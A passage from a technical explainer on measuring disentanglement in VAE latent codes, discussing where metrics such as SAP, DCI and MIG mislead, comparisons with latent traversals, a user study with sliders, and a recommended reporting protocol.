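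A linear probe that uses both latents at once avoids this mistake. In code A it predicts size from z₁ alone, despite the correlation, so DCI disentanglement is 1 for code A and 0 for code B. Alternatively, choosing or reweighting the test images to make the factors independent returns SAP to 1 for code A and 0 for code B, but this works only if the data contain enough of the rare combinations.

### Lost information that looks like mixing

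A low score may also mean that the code has lost a factor or stores it too noisily, as happens at high β. Suppose each latent in code A is its factor plus random noise of the same variance. SAP is then 0.5, the same as for a noiseless code rotated by 30 degrees. But the latents together explain all of the factors' variance in the rotated code and only half in the noisy one, so a few labels are enough to undo the rotation but not to recover the information lost to noise.

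A code can also score high while barely capturing one of the factors. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* describes a code in which one latent has an importance of 1 for the first factor, while the other has importances of 0.01 and 0.09 for the two factors. Its DCI disentanglement is 0.957 because the useful latent gets 91% of the weight. Reporting informativeness separately for each factor would show the problem.

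### When scores and traversals disagree

*A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics* (Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels, 2019) compared five disentanglement scores with latent traversals for six kinds of VAE trained on the simple renderings from MPI3D. DIP-VAE-II came last on four of the scores but second on the fifth, the FactorVAE score. Its traversals looked promising, however, and it left the fewest latents unused. None of the six models looked truly disentangled.

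Abdi and colleagues concluded that all five scores were inadequate. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, since they judged the traversals by eye and considered their training time too short. MIG and SAP can also be legitimately lower when a model spreads factors across more latents. Such spreading would not explain the low IRS, though, so DIP-VAE-II may have mixed factors in ways the traversals did not reveal.

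More fundamentally, scores can disagree with traversals because the usual scores test only the encoder, while a traversal tests the decoder. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with "sentences" of four numbered letters, such as A9 B17 C13 D3, in which each letter's number was a factor. They took the trained VAE with the highest BetaVAE score and the one with the highest MIG, then moved from one code to another, changing one latent at a time.

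With an ideal code, each latent changed its own letter. In the model with the best BetaVAE score, the first latent changed the number on the A, and the other three latents changed nothing. In the model with the best MIG, the first latent changed both A and B, and the other three changed nothing. The best of several models may still be poor, and the paper shows only one such path for each. The decoder also always chose the most likely letter, which would hide weak effects. Still, nobody could use either model to edit the third or fourth letter.

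### Asking people to use the latents

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could use a model's latents. Participants saw a target image and a starting image, with a slider for each latent. They moved the sliders until the decoded image matched the target closely enough, and could skip a question after about 30 seconds.

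The team used two data sets, dSprites and Sinelines, which consists of curves made by adding a wave to a straight line. For each data set, 15 people recruited online tried three models with five latents: a plain autoencoder, a VAE, and a generator whose sliders controlled the true factors. Each person was given five targets per model and rated the difficulty from 1 to 7.

| Data and model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Targets matched | Difficulty |
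|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

The models rank in the same order by computed score and by success rate on both data sets. That is encouraging, but this is a fairly easy test because each data set has only three models, one of them perfect by construction. The difficulty ratings agree less well with the scores. Both VAEs had a DCI score of 0.40, but people found the dSprites VAE almost as hard as the autoencoder and the Sinelines VAE almost as easy as the true factors.

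A participant who was thinking aloud gave a likely reason. The participant found two of the dSprites VAE's sliders confusing because they were "moving the object in the diagonal way". Code B's latents mix two factors in much the same way.

Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler task, in which people looked at traversals or example images and guessed whether a latent's value was low, medium or high. The task did not clearly separate the models. On Sinelines with example images, people guessed correctly 81% of the time for the autoencoder but 65% for the true factors. Some participants said they matched pictures without trying to understand the latent. Looking at static traversals is therefore a poor substitute for using the controls.

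On MNIST, which has no complete set of known factors, another 105 people tested seven models. Among the models with five latents, the plain autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction error, but people matched only 38% of the targets with it, compared with 62% with a β-TCVAE and 73% with a version trained with digit labels. The real gap may be larger, because the team excluded anyone who matched no targets. The test has practical limits. Most participants in the think-aloud sessions complained that the measured match differed from their own sense of similarity, and dozens of sliders would overwhelm people.

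### What to report

A short protocol covers most of these problems:

1. **Informativeness beside modularity.** Give both for every factor, with the table of latents against factors. State the probe, the number of bins, the number of labelled images and the rule for dropping collapsed latents.
2. **All seeds.** Include the failed runs, and show the individual scores as well as their average. Repeat the scoring on several samples of images to see how much of the spread comes from the score itself.
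3. **A plain autoencoder.** Train it with the same architecture and number of latents but no KL term, and score it in the same way. If it does about as well as the VAE, the KL term and the encoder's noise have not helped.
4. **A randomly rotated code.** Scale the VAE's active latents to variance 1, apply a random rotation and score the result. Repeat this many times. For two independent factors stored without noise, random rotations average 0.64 on SAP and 0.90 on MCC, so even scores that sound good may be no better than chance. The averages are lower for larger codes.
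5. **Traversals from several starting points.** Choose at least five images at random, move every active latent across the range it takes in the data, and show all the results. If people will edit images with the model, let some of them try the sliders as well.
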